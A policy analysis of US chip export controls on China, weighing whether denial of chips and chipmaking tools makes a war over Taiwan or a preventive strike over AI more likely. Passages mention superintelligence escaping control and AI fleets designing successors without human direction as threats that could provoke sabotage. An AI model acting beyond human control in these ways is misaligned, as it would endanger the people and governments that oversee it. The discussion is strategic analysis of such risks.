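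In the model, the best US tariff raises the cost of Chinese imports by 13 per cent if the government ignores the risk of war, because the tariff improves US terms of trade. If the government takes that risk into account, the figure falls to 8 per cent. But if the initial chance of peace is 70 per cent or less, a small amount of decoupling can help the United States by reducing its losses in a war it may be unable to avoid.

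These estimates depend heavily on how safe the world was to begin with. They use a value of *N* at which peace was only just certain in 2018, so any fall in the cost of war immediately creates some risk. A fall of only about 1.5 per cent in the combined cost lowers the chance of peace by three percentage points. If *N* were 5 per cent smaller, the same tariff would not change the chance of peace.

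The paper also assumes that other countries stay neutral and that both sides suffer similar damage in a conventional war, but a war over Taiwan would probably involve American allies and could turn nuclear. The paper studies tariffs rather than chip controls, uses trade data that end in 2020, and gives Taiwan no separate role.

Chip controls block much less trade than the simulated tariff. If the effect were proportional to the value of the trade blocked, blocking $20 billion would lower the chance of peace by less than 0.2 points. The true effect could be larger, because advanced chips are harder to replace than most imports, or zero if peace was more secure than assumed in the simulation.

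### What could China still lose?

The Ukraine study's most useful result for chip denial is the distinction between trade a state has already lost and trade it would lose by attacking. American chip controls apply in peacetime whatever China does about Taiwan, so they resemble the sanctions that slightly lowered the chance of peace in the study's model. But China could still lose some important supplies if it attacked.

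| Item | China's position in late 2026 | Could an attack cost China more? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's best accelerators | Barred, though some arrive through smugglers | Only what it still gets illegally |
| Nvidia's H200 | Washington allows some sales, but Beijing has held up imports | Yes, if China starts buying it in large numbers |
| Ordinary Taiwanese chips | Mostly legal | Yes |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | Never available | No |
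| Older lithography machines, parts and servicing | Partly restricted | Yes |
| Chip-design software | Available again since July 2025 | Yes |

This suggests that a ban on chips and a ban on chipmaking machines may affect the risk of war differently. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, calls for tighter controls on the machines and their parts so that China has to keep importing chips. He thinks this could make Beijing less confident of surviving a cut-off of those imports after an attack on Taiwan. He compares chips to oil and says the aim is mainly to stop China from becoming OPEC, the oil exporters' group, not to stop it from buying oil.

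Pottinger points out that China's own toolmakers depend on foreign parts. Naura, the largest, sold $1.2 billion of equipment in 2021 and bought parts from American, European and Japanese suppliers. Denying China these parts would slow its efforts to replace ASML and the American toolmakers. But, as Pham and Scholten argue, it would also give China another reason to replace the foreign parts suppliers.

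Chip denial could plausibly make a war over Taiwan less likely at first and more likely later. Controls on equipment should keep China dependent on foreign chips until it has usable extreme-ultraviolet machines of its own, probably after 2030. Chinese replacements could then begin to reduce what it would lose in a war. China would probably have the most to lose if other countries sold it chips but withheld the machines. That would work only if China bought the chips, and Beijing's handling of the H200 suggests that it might not.

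### Would denial weaken an invasion force?

Controls on AI chips would do little to stop an invasion in the next few years, because most weapons use ordinary chips that China makes itself. The controls could slow the Chinese military's use of AI for planning, intelligence and autonomous weapons. Domino Theory cites a Georgetown University study of 2,857 AI-related Chinese military contracts from 2023 and 2024, which found that the number of contracts rose 16 per cent between the two years. That shows strong demand, but the armed forces need far fewer chips than the large AI companies do, and Beijing could supply the military first.

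Denying China advanced chips may weaken its forces more in the 2030s than today, which could deter a later attack or encourage an earlier one. China's visible military pressure on Taiwan has not fallen since the chip controls began. Domino Theory counts seven major exercises around the island since August 2022, including practice blockades.

### How much do chips matter to Beijing?

China's official reasons for using force against Taiwan do not include chips. The 2005 Anti-Secession Law authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if major incidents occur that would lead to secession, or if peaceful unification becomes impossible. China's 2022 white paper on Taiwan describes force as a last resort. China shelled islands held by Taiwan's government in the 1950s and fired missiles into nearby waters in 1995 and 1996, long before the dispute over AI accelerators began.

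Official texts may leave out motives that would embarrass the government, so other statements by Chinese officials and experts also matter. The clearest example is Chen Wenling's call to seize TSMC, but Chen is a think-tank economist and was discussing a response to sweeping sanctions. On 31 October 2025, the day after Trump and Xi met in Busan, the Chinese embassy posted that a Chinese satellite system could watch Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has its headquarters and eight factories. Domino Theory reads the post as a threat to the chip supply. It may have been, but it was formally a warning to Taiwanese "separatist forces", and any military planner would watch such an important site.

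Chinese experts have more often called for making chips at home. Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told the Global Times that China must not waver on domestic production even if Washington relaxed its controls. Beijing's subsidies and its reluctance to buy the H200 are consistent with that advice. They suggest that Beijing is responding to chip denial mainly through industrial policy, though they do not rule out military planning.

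Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also expect politics to matter most. They point to Taiwanese voters' growing rejection of unification and to the Communist Party's promise to achieve it. They note that Xi has told the armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, which does not mean he has decided to attack. China's property slump, youth unemployment, military corruption scandals and lack of recent combat experience weigh against an early war.

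The model by Mayer and colleagues shows why these political motives could outweigh trade. In one extension, an authoritarian leader gains personally from fighting, which makes peace less likely. Mayer and colleagues leave this gain out of their estimates because they cannot measure it, though for Taiwan it could easily be the largest number in the calculation.

Chips may influence how China uses force more than whether it does. With a blockade, China could stop Taiwan's exports without landing troops or damaging the factories, and could lift it if the harm to China grew too great. But Chinese electronics factories would lose their supply of Taiwanese chips if Taiwan refused to sell to China during the blockade. The more of those chips China can make at home, the longer it could keep a blockade going.

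## Would falling behind in advanced AI give a state reason to attack?

Falling behind in AI could give a state reason to attack if its leaders believed that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage and that only an attack would stop it. China's leaders show little sign of believing this in late 2026. Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, and Beijing has turned away foreign chips that would have helped it catch up. The danger would grow if AI began to improve itself quickly while China lost its less drastic ways of keeping up, some of which the chip controls are meant to block.

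### Why AI might shift power suddenly

A state that falls behind in warships or missiles can usually see the gap widen over years. Some analysts expect a gap in AI to widen faster because AI can do research, including research on AI. They expect companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most mental work. Copies of it could then help design superintelligence, which would far exceed people at nearly all mental work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the coding agents that AI companies already use as an early stage of this process. It also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

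If AI research sped up, a lead of a few months would matter much more. At ten times today's speed, a rival three months behind would lack advances that now take 30 months to develop.

A country's computing power would then determine how many automated researchers it could run. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company Anthropic, cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. With equally good models, the United States could run about 11 times as many automated researchers, who would find ways to get more out of the same chips. Chip denial, which at first only slows the target's growth, could therefore put it permanently behind.

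Some writers think the state leading in advanced AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough military and economic superiority to impose its will on every other state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that rivals might risk nuclear war to prevent this, because they would see it as a threat to their existence as sovereign states.

There are good reasons to doubt that the shift would be so complete. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, points out that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and weapons, which might prove slow or unworkable. An enemy's nuclear weapons would be the hardest obstacle. A superintelligence might help find the enemy's submarines or build a better missile defence, but James Fearon argues that fairly simple countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and the leading state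 would have to stop nearly every warhead. A state that kept even a few dozen usable warheads would be very hard to conquer, however far behind it was in AI.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to manage this danger in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect any state that bids for AI dominance to face threats of sabotage from its rivals, by cyberattack or, in extreme cases, by physical attack. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

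*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that no government could trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. It also argues that a capable state could disrupt a rival's frontier AI, which depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury and on companies with weak security, and that a government expecting such disruption has less reason to race. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to make threats of disruption more orderly by agreeing on steps of escalation, discussing what would trigger them, and eventually letting inspectors check data centres. One trigger they name is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human direction.

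A simple game shows how the threat of sabotage might work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. But if sabotage would reduce a lone racer's payoff by 6, and the chance of sabotage is above one in six, the expected payoff from racing alone falls below 3. Each side would then rather hold back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the two powers are already in this second kind of game, which they call a trust dilemma, because a race to superintelligence would itself risk war and loss of control. In such a game, both sides can still end up racing if neither is sure the other will hold back.

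Critics have disputed nearly every step of the proposal. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observe that AI progress lacks the clear red line of nuclear deterrence, where everyone knows when an attack has happened. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that the proposal understates how hard it is to see how far a rival has got. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the plan as first written does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. It also raises the concern that AI could go from automated research to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond.

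Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months or years, and that vague threats often work. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no state has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect because a blackout is a single event that everyone would notice, while a company can hand its research over to AI gradually, and at each step a rival could reasonably wait a bit longer.

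In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, doubts that either side would carry out the threat. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government watches the other's laboratories and fears acting too late.

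Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race creates this fear even without their proposal. They are right about the motive, but a government that adopts sabotage as a doctrine also has to prepare the attacks, and the other side may discover those preparations during a crisis.

They compare their idea to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison has become less convincing, because five months after they made it, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

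The two camps give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting them in ways a rival could read as preparation for a breakout, since the threat of sabotage works only if the data centres stay vulnerable. Mazarr wants to disperse and harden them so that no attack can succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of sabotage. Hardened data centres would probably be safer once finished, but while the work was under way, a frightened rival would know that its chance to attack was disappearing.

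Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the argument, assuming that the United States leads. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if America alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China would sabotage American AI and the United States would not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, and the sabotage he has in mind includes cyberattacks, which are far more likely than missiles.

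### When would an attack look worthwhile?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, judge the probability of war over AGI to be low in absolute terms. RAND's later report on the subject, quoted by Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, names four things that would affect the decision:

- how large, fast and lasting the leaders expect the shift in power to be
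- how well an attack would work
- what it would cost
- whether they think conflict with the rival, or blackmail by it, is coming anyway

Leaders are most tempted to attack when they expect whoever gets AGI first to gain explosive growth and a lasting military advantage, and think they can stop a rival from getting it first without starting a general war. The report warns that they might then gamble on an attack.

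Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view from theories of major war, including Copeland's work on states that fear decline. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

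The third risk gives a trailing state another reason to interfere, because an American superintelligence that escaped control would threaten China even if Washington meant China no harm. It also gives the two governments a reason to cooperate, since neither wants the other to lose control. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the governments share safety methods, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

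*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a formal model published in December 2025, gives a more pessimistic account of why fear of disaster might not restrain anyone. In a nuclear standoff, suppose a first strike costs *I* to mount and succeeds with probability *π*. If it fails, the attacker suffers damage *D*. The prize must then be worth at least

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

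With *I* at 1 and *π* at 0.9, the prize must be worth about 12 if failure costs 100, and about 112 if it costs 1,000, so greater destruction makes striking less attractive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that this does not hold in an AI race. If the rival will go ahead regardless, a state that waits faces the same risk of catastrophe as one that races. In a simplified version, *D* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so the prize must be worth only *I*/*π*, or about 1.1, however large the disaster.

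The result depends on two strong assumptions: that the rival cannot be stopped, and that the loser is left with nothing and cannot retaliate. The second assumption is false if the loser still has a working nuclear arsenal. The model is also about whether to race and deploy AI, so it suggests that warnings of catastrophe will not slow a determined racer, but not that the racer will attack.

Analysts disagree about whether fast or slow AI progress would be more dangerous. According to RAND's later report, the danger will be lower if AI spreads slowly, because states will think they have time to catch up. In RAND's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress could be more stable, because the danger lies in a long and ambiguous approach to AGI. Delaney's analysis suggests that both could be right.

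| Time from automated AI research to superintelligence | Could the trailing state respond in time? | Could the leader get far ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | Probably not | Yes |
| Months to a few years | Probably | Yes |
| Much longer | Yes | Probably not, because others would follow |

The middle row describes the most dangerous case, because the trailing state has time to see what is coming and a strong reason to act. Most of the projections Hendrycks and Khoja rely on fall in that row.

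### Does China have a reason to attack in late 2026?

These accounts suggest that a trailing state would attack only if it believed its rival would soon gain a decisive advantage, knew enough about the rival's progress to choose when to strike, had a target it could hit with consequences it could bear, and saw no easier way to catch up.

China's leaders do not seem to hold the first belief. CNAS found in August 2026 that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but was not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see no approaching moment of strategic defeat and think that spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues write that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were racing to superintelligence.

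Public statements are a poor guide to what a secretive government fears, but Beijing's handling of Nvidia's H200 supports the same conclusion. Beijing steered its companies away from the H200, even though it was the best chip they could legally buy. That choice makes sense only if Beijing expects a long contest, since a government that expected the next two years of AI to decide its survival would hardly do this.

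Alarm in China appears to be growing, though. After Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a machine gun. Anthropic also reports that more researchers in China's AI laboratories and policy circles now worry about AI safety, though the laboratories' safety practices still lag behind American ones. That worry is more about AI itself than about American domination, and it could lead to talks as easily as to conflict. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

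On the second condition, China can probably learn a good deal about American AI. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax. But American companies have stronger models than the ones they release, and a government that knows how a model performs must still predict how it will affect the balance of power, which Delaney thinks is far harder than espionage. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might misread even good intelligence.

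China could attack data centres or chip factories, but doing so would be dangerous. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war with the United States. China would have to start a war with a nuclear-armed power, and a few strikes would not stop an industry spread over many sites. Taiwan's chip factories are closer and fewer, but attacking them would also cut off chips that China still buys, and could start the same war.

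The last condition is the furthest from being met. A state whose best models are about three months behind can expect to match the next American advance soon after it appears, whether by distillation, theft or its own research. Delaney lists this confidence among the main reasons China might never resort to sabotage. Chip denial affects this condition more directly than the others. If controls on chips, rented computing power and distillation all worked as their supporters hope, China would have fewer peaceful ways to keep up, and its leaders might take the possibility of a decisive American lead more seriously.

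The leading state also has a motive to attack. Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI would already know its value and might feel strong enough to win. CNAS recommends that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. This gives Chinese planners some reason to worry that catching up could provoke an attack.

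### Would a wider lead be safer?

Supporters of strict controls reply that a narrow lead is more dangerous than a wide one. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, calls a close contest "destabilizing" and wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argues that in a tight race companies will skip safety work and governments will be afraid to regulate, and that China will negotiate more seriously if it is behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued similarly in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States give up some of it to work on safety.

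Both arguments imply that a wider lead leaves a rival less to gain from sabotage, though neither is mainly about preventing an attack. Suppose an attack could delay the leader by six months. A rival three months behind would end up three months ahead, but a rival 18 months behind would still be 12 months behind and would face retaliation.

A wide lead can keep the peace only if the leader reaches it without being attacked first. In the bargaining model described earlier, a state fights because it expects its position to get worse, so a growing lead is more dangerous than one that has stopped growing. If the American lead grew from three months to 18, China would have the most reason to act while it was growing. Rendall and colleagues similarly criticize Aschenbrenner for seeming to assume that China would not start a preventive war, and that the United States could then either intimidate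 Beijing or disarm it with acceptable losses.

The lead also has to be secure. If Chinese intelligence can copy the best American models, the United States will have only a narrow lead despite its efforts to build a wide one. Preventing this requires much better security, which would also make American progress harder for China to see and could reinforce China's worst suspicions about it.

Most of all, China has to believe that losing would be tolerable. Delaney mentions that the US could make its restraint believable by training AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build successors without that rule. He doubts Washington would accept such a tight constraint. China's own nuclear forces are a better guarantee for now, because they do not depend on American promises. An American lead in AI that leaves those forces intact gives China much less reason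 to attack than one that seems likely to neutralise them.

The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The Soviet Union was far behind in a technology that had just destroyed two cities. The Soviets spied, kept a large army in Europe and built their own bomb, and the United States did not attack to stop them. But the first American arsenal was small, and Stalin could reasonably expect to catch up within a few years.

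## What does the risk of cornering a target mean for the design of controls?

The risk of cornering a target is a good reason to design controls carefully but a weak reason to abandon them. Controls are less likely to provoke violence if they leave the target most of its other trade, shift power slowly, and leave it in a position it can accept. These features all have drawbacks, since narrow rules are easier to evade and slow ones give the target time to stockpile. American controls have recently become broader, and Congress may soon write some of them into law.

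### Narrow or broad?

A narrow control bars sales to military users but lets civilian companies buy the same chip. It leaves the target with more to lose in a war, but it works only if the sender can find out who uses the chips. Pottinger thinks finding out is hopeless in China, because Beijing can secretly order any company to help the armed forces. The Bureau of Industry and Security reportedly had, at times, only two officers in China to check on buyers. Pottinger would assume that China will break any promise about end use that it can. He would also stop sales of machines for making 28-nanometre chips, which are used in both cars and weapons.

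Paul Nadeau, a researcher in Tokyo, draws the opposite lesson from the same mixing of civilian and military industry. In the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war*, he argues that controls aimed at military technology will in practice hold back almost everything China produces, which makes it look as if Washington wants to stop China's economic growth. He wants the United States to state the goal of the controls, to avoid a spiral of escalation and make it easier for allies to join.

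A sender can partly escape this dilemma by banning sales of only a few products, but to every buyer in the target country. If officials ban accelerator sales to all Chinese companies, they do not have to guess which companies work for the army, and the ban still affects only a small part of China's trade. Pottinger's proposal for 28-nanometre machines would affect much more of the civilian economy.

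Even narrow controls tend to widen, as CoCom's lists did, because when a target finds a way round a rule, the sender has to extend it or accept that it no longer works. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting round existing restrictions. A week later the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian organisations to the Entity List. Planners in Beijing cannot tell where this expansion will stop, even if officials in Washington can see it as maintaining existing controls.

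### Fast or slow?

In the bargaining example used earlier, the target fights if its chance of winning a war is about to fall from 50 to 30 per cent in a single year. If the fall takes *n* equal yearly steps, the share of the disputed prize that the sender must offer in the first year is

0.45 + 1.8/*n*

| Years the decline takes | Share the sender must offer in year 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | War |
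| 2 | 1.35 | War |
| 3 | 1.05 | War |
| 4 | 0.90 | A deal is possible |
| 10 | 0.63 | A deal is possible |

The sender cannot offer the target more than the whole prize, so a decline over three years or less leads to war. A slower decline makes a deal possible and reduces how much the sender must offer.

Phasing in controls also gives the target time to build up stocks. Chinese firms stockpiled foreign memory before the restrictions of December 2024, and a published timetable would have helped them buy more. The sender can avoid much of this problem with accelerators, because even a ban that starts overnight takes effect gradually while the target's existing chips keep running. Cutting off parts and servicing for chipmaking machines would do damage much sooner, so a phased schedule would be more useful for those controls.

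Several restrictions together can still produce a fast shift. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. It estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 sales, would double the American lead in 2027, from six times the Chinese total to 12 times. A government that already feared falling behind in AI would notice a change of that size, even though computing power is not the same as military strength.

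### Terms for relief

A sunset clause ends a control on a set date unless the sender renews it. Under the truce between the United States and China, by contrast, the restrictions return unless the two governments act. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the return of the affiliates rule from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. China then suspended its own controls on 16 American organisations for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). These extensions keep both sides talking, but they are too short for companies to rely on when planning a factory.

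Stating the terms for lifting controls works well when the sender wants a particular change, as ZTE's settlement showed. Such terms are much harder to write when the aim is to deny the target a technology. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Under that aim, there is no condition a target could meet to have the controls lifted.

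The older policy that Sullivan rejected, staying a couple of generations ahead, gives the target some relief because the chips it can buy keep improving. Suppose the best chips double in performance every two years and the United States sells each chip to China once it is four years old. China's best legal chip would always be a quarter as powerful as the newest one, whereas under a fixed ceiling the gap would keep growing. A steady gap gives the target less reason to act early, though China could buy older chips in large numbers and train strong models on them.

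Supporters of denial object that easing controls rewards the target for applying pressure. Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 again after China had withheld rare earths, and Beijing could reasonably conclude that withholding them works. The state imposing the controls can reduce this problem by setting the terms for easing them before a dispute starts, so that relief depends on a date or an inspection instead of a threat.

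Relief can also come too late to change much. In July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). In August Beijing let the first ones in for ByteDance and Tencent, under its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese chips had largely taken over the market by then.

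### Use it now or hold it back?

A sanction deters an attack only if attacking would leave the target worse off than keeping the peace. Suppose the target values peace at 3 and a successful attack at 5, and the sanction lowers its payoff by 4.

| Sanction | Value of peace | Value of attacking | What the target does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | Attacks |
| Threatened in case of attack | 3 | 1 | Keeps the peace |
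| Already imposed | −1 | 1 | Attacks |
| Already imposed, and makes the attack worth 3 less | −1 | −2 | Keeps the peace |

Once the sender has imposed the sanction, the target loses 4 whatever it does, so the loss no longer gives it a reason to hold back. Imposing a sanction early therefore removes its deterrent value, and the simulation of Russia and Ukraine produced the same pattern. But as the last row shows, early denial can still prevent an attack if it weakens the target's forces enough.

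A sender should therefore deny in advance the goods that matter most on the battlefield, and hold back sanctions that would mainly hurt the civilian economy. AI accelerators are hard to assign to either group because nobody knows how much they will matter in a war.

Threats also have weaknesses. In the example, the target attacks unless it thinks the sanction is more likely than not to follow an attack. The target may also use the warning to stockpile. A threat to cut off chipmaking technology would also need firm promises from allies, which are hard to get. *Choking on Export Controls?* (Kilcrease, 2025) calls the 2023 agreement with Japan and the Netherlands a political success, but notes that neither country ever matched all the American rules. For example, neither barred its citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories.

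### What the reversals did to credibility

A target has to believe that the sender will carry out its threats and keep its promises. In 2025 and 2026, Washington gave China reason to doubt both by reversing itself on the H20, the affiliates rule and the H200.

Different parts of the government also seem to have pursued different policies at once. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed staff in recent months to approve sales faster. In November 2026 the same bureau issued the toughest chip rule of Trump's second term. According to its press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

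Beijing can learn from this that American relief and restrictions may not last, which gives it reason to build its own industry in case the relief ends, and to retaliate and wait in case the restrictions do. In Copeland's theory, doubts about future supply make peace less valuable to a dependent state even while the chips still arrive.

But a more predictable policy would be safer only if the target could accept the future it expects. A permanent and total cut-off would be very predictable, but it would leave China with little reason to wait. The reversals have at least let China keep hoping for a better deal.

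Rhodium Group expects US policy on chip controls to stay muddled because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep gaining and losing influence. Meanwhile, China would keep replacing American chips.

### The bills before Congress

Three bills would take some of these decisions away from the president. Congressional leaders have put all three into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years.

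| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and give Congress power over exports of advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track their chips, to combat smuggling |
| MATCH Act | Push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China |

The AI Overwatch Act entered the Senate's version of the defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). A senior House Republican released the full text on 8 December, and the House could vote that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). For the measures to become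 law, both chambers still had to pass the bill and Trump had to sign it.

The bills gained support after reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information.

If the bill passes, Trump could not offer China Blackwell chips in a trade deal until about mid-2028, though he could still allow H200 sales case by case. The Commerce Department would also have to require licences for remote access to AI chips, so a president could not simply drop that restriction in return for soybeans or rare earths. Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, told Reuters that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act. The act would still stop exporters from using American technology in several advanced tools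 that they can now sell to China.

A law would make it more believable that the United States will deny China chips, but it would also make it harder for Washington to promise relief. The 18-month limit partly offsets this by giving Beijing a date to wait for, though Blackwell will be about four years old by then. Congress could also extend the ban, and it was slow to lift its old trade restriction on Russia.

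Opposition to the chip measures has been weaker than the chip industry might have hoped. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argues for leaving them out to avoid harming American industry. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has stopped pushing for chip controls. The bill still includes the measures. Senate Democrats were already pressing Trump over export controls in September (*AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, Roll Call, 2026), and their party won the November elections.

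### The case for firm denial

Pottinger, Anthropic and many members of Congress favour firm denial. Pottinger accepts that export controls tend to delay an adversary rather than stop it, but thinks the delay is worth having. Rhodium Group's estimates for 2030 suggest the size of the lead that firm controls might preserve. The table shows American computing power as a multiple of what Chinese firms could use.

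| American policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Bargain over access | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce controls firmly | 17 times | 5 times |

Anthropic adds that time matters most just before AI becomes able to build its own successors. It also argues that the United States can slow its own development for safety only if China slows too.

Denying a state advanced chips may directly prevent some military harm. Pottinger cites a 2021 report that American chip technology had helped China overtake the United States in hypersonic weapons. Phytium, a Chinese company, designed chips for military supercomputers, and TSMC made them until Washington blacklisted Phytium.

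The best argument for firmness is that fear of provoking the target can give it a veto over controls. Suppose one target in ten would really attack under pressure, but all ten can threaten to. If the sender gives way to every threat, all ten will make one, and the sender can no longer tell which target is dangerous. Costly actions, such as calling up reserves or moving large numbers of troops, are better evidence of a willingness to attack than angry statements.

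China's record since 2022 supports this argument on the question of war. In 2022 Marianne Lu, a Stanford student, warned in the South China Morning Post's *US chip ban* that China might strike back if it felt it had nothing to lose, and named rare earths as a possible weapon. China later used them this way and won real concessions, but it did not use force.

### The case for restraint

Advocates of restraint want different things. Copeland and Beckley accept targeted controls but fear a broad embargo, and Nadeau wants the controls to have a stated goal. Huang wants to sell Nvidia's chips, but the strongest case for restraint does not depend on the company's revenue.

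Firm denial may achieve less than Rhodium's table suggests, because the table treats the growth of China's chip industry as separate from American policy, when each may affect the other. Chinese experts in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) say that pressure could speed up the move to Chinese chips. They have an interest in saying so, but Huawei did gain customers when Nvidia lost them. If firm denial made Chinese production grow quickly instead of slowly, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as if Washington had bargained and Chinese production had grown slowly.

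China's restraint so far is also weaker evidence than it looks, because China tolerated the controls while its companies could still smuggle chips, rent them abroad and learn from American models. Washington is now trying to close all these routes at once, and nobody has seen how Beijing behaves when it loses them.

A war between the United States and China could do enormous harm, so even a small increase in its likelihood matters. A policy that raised the chance of war by one in a thousand each year would add about 1 percentage point over a decade. Many people would think that too great a risk to take for a larger lead in AI if the war could turn nuclear. But no one can show that chip controls raise the risk by even that much, and advocates of restraint rarely say how much pressure they would accept.

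Neither side has set a clear test for its own policy, so the failure conditions in the table are inferred from the outcome each side most wants to avoid.

| Who | Preferred policy | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pottinger | Broad limits on chipmaking tools | China dominates chipmaking and can cut off democracies |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls soon | China catches up as AI begins to improve itself |
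| Huang | Sell chips to China | China stops needing American technology |
| Nadeau | Controls tied to a stated goal | Escalation without an end point, and allies who stay out |
| Copeland | Narrow controls | China expects to lose most of its trade and sees less reason for peace |

Pottinger and Huang fear nearly the same outcome, a China that no longer needs foreign chip technology. Pottinger thinks selling China chipmaking tools brings this closer, while Huang thinks refusing to sell it chips does. Both could be right, since China can learn from the tools it buys and build replacements for the chips it can't buy.
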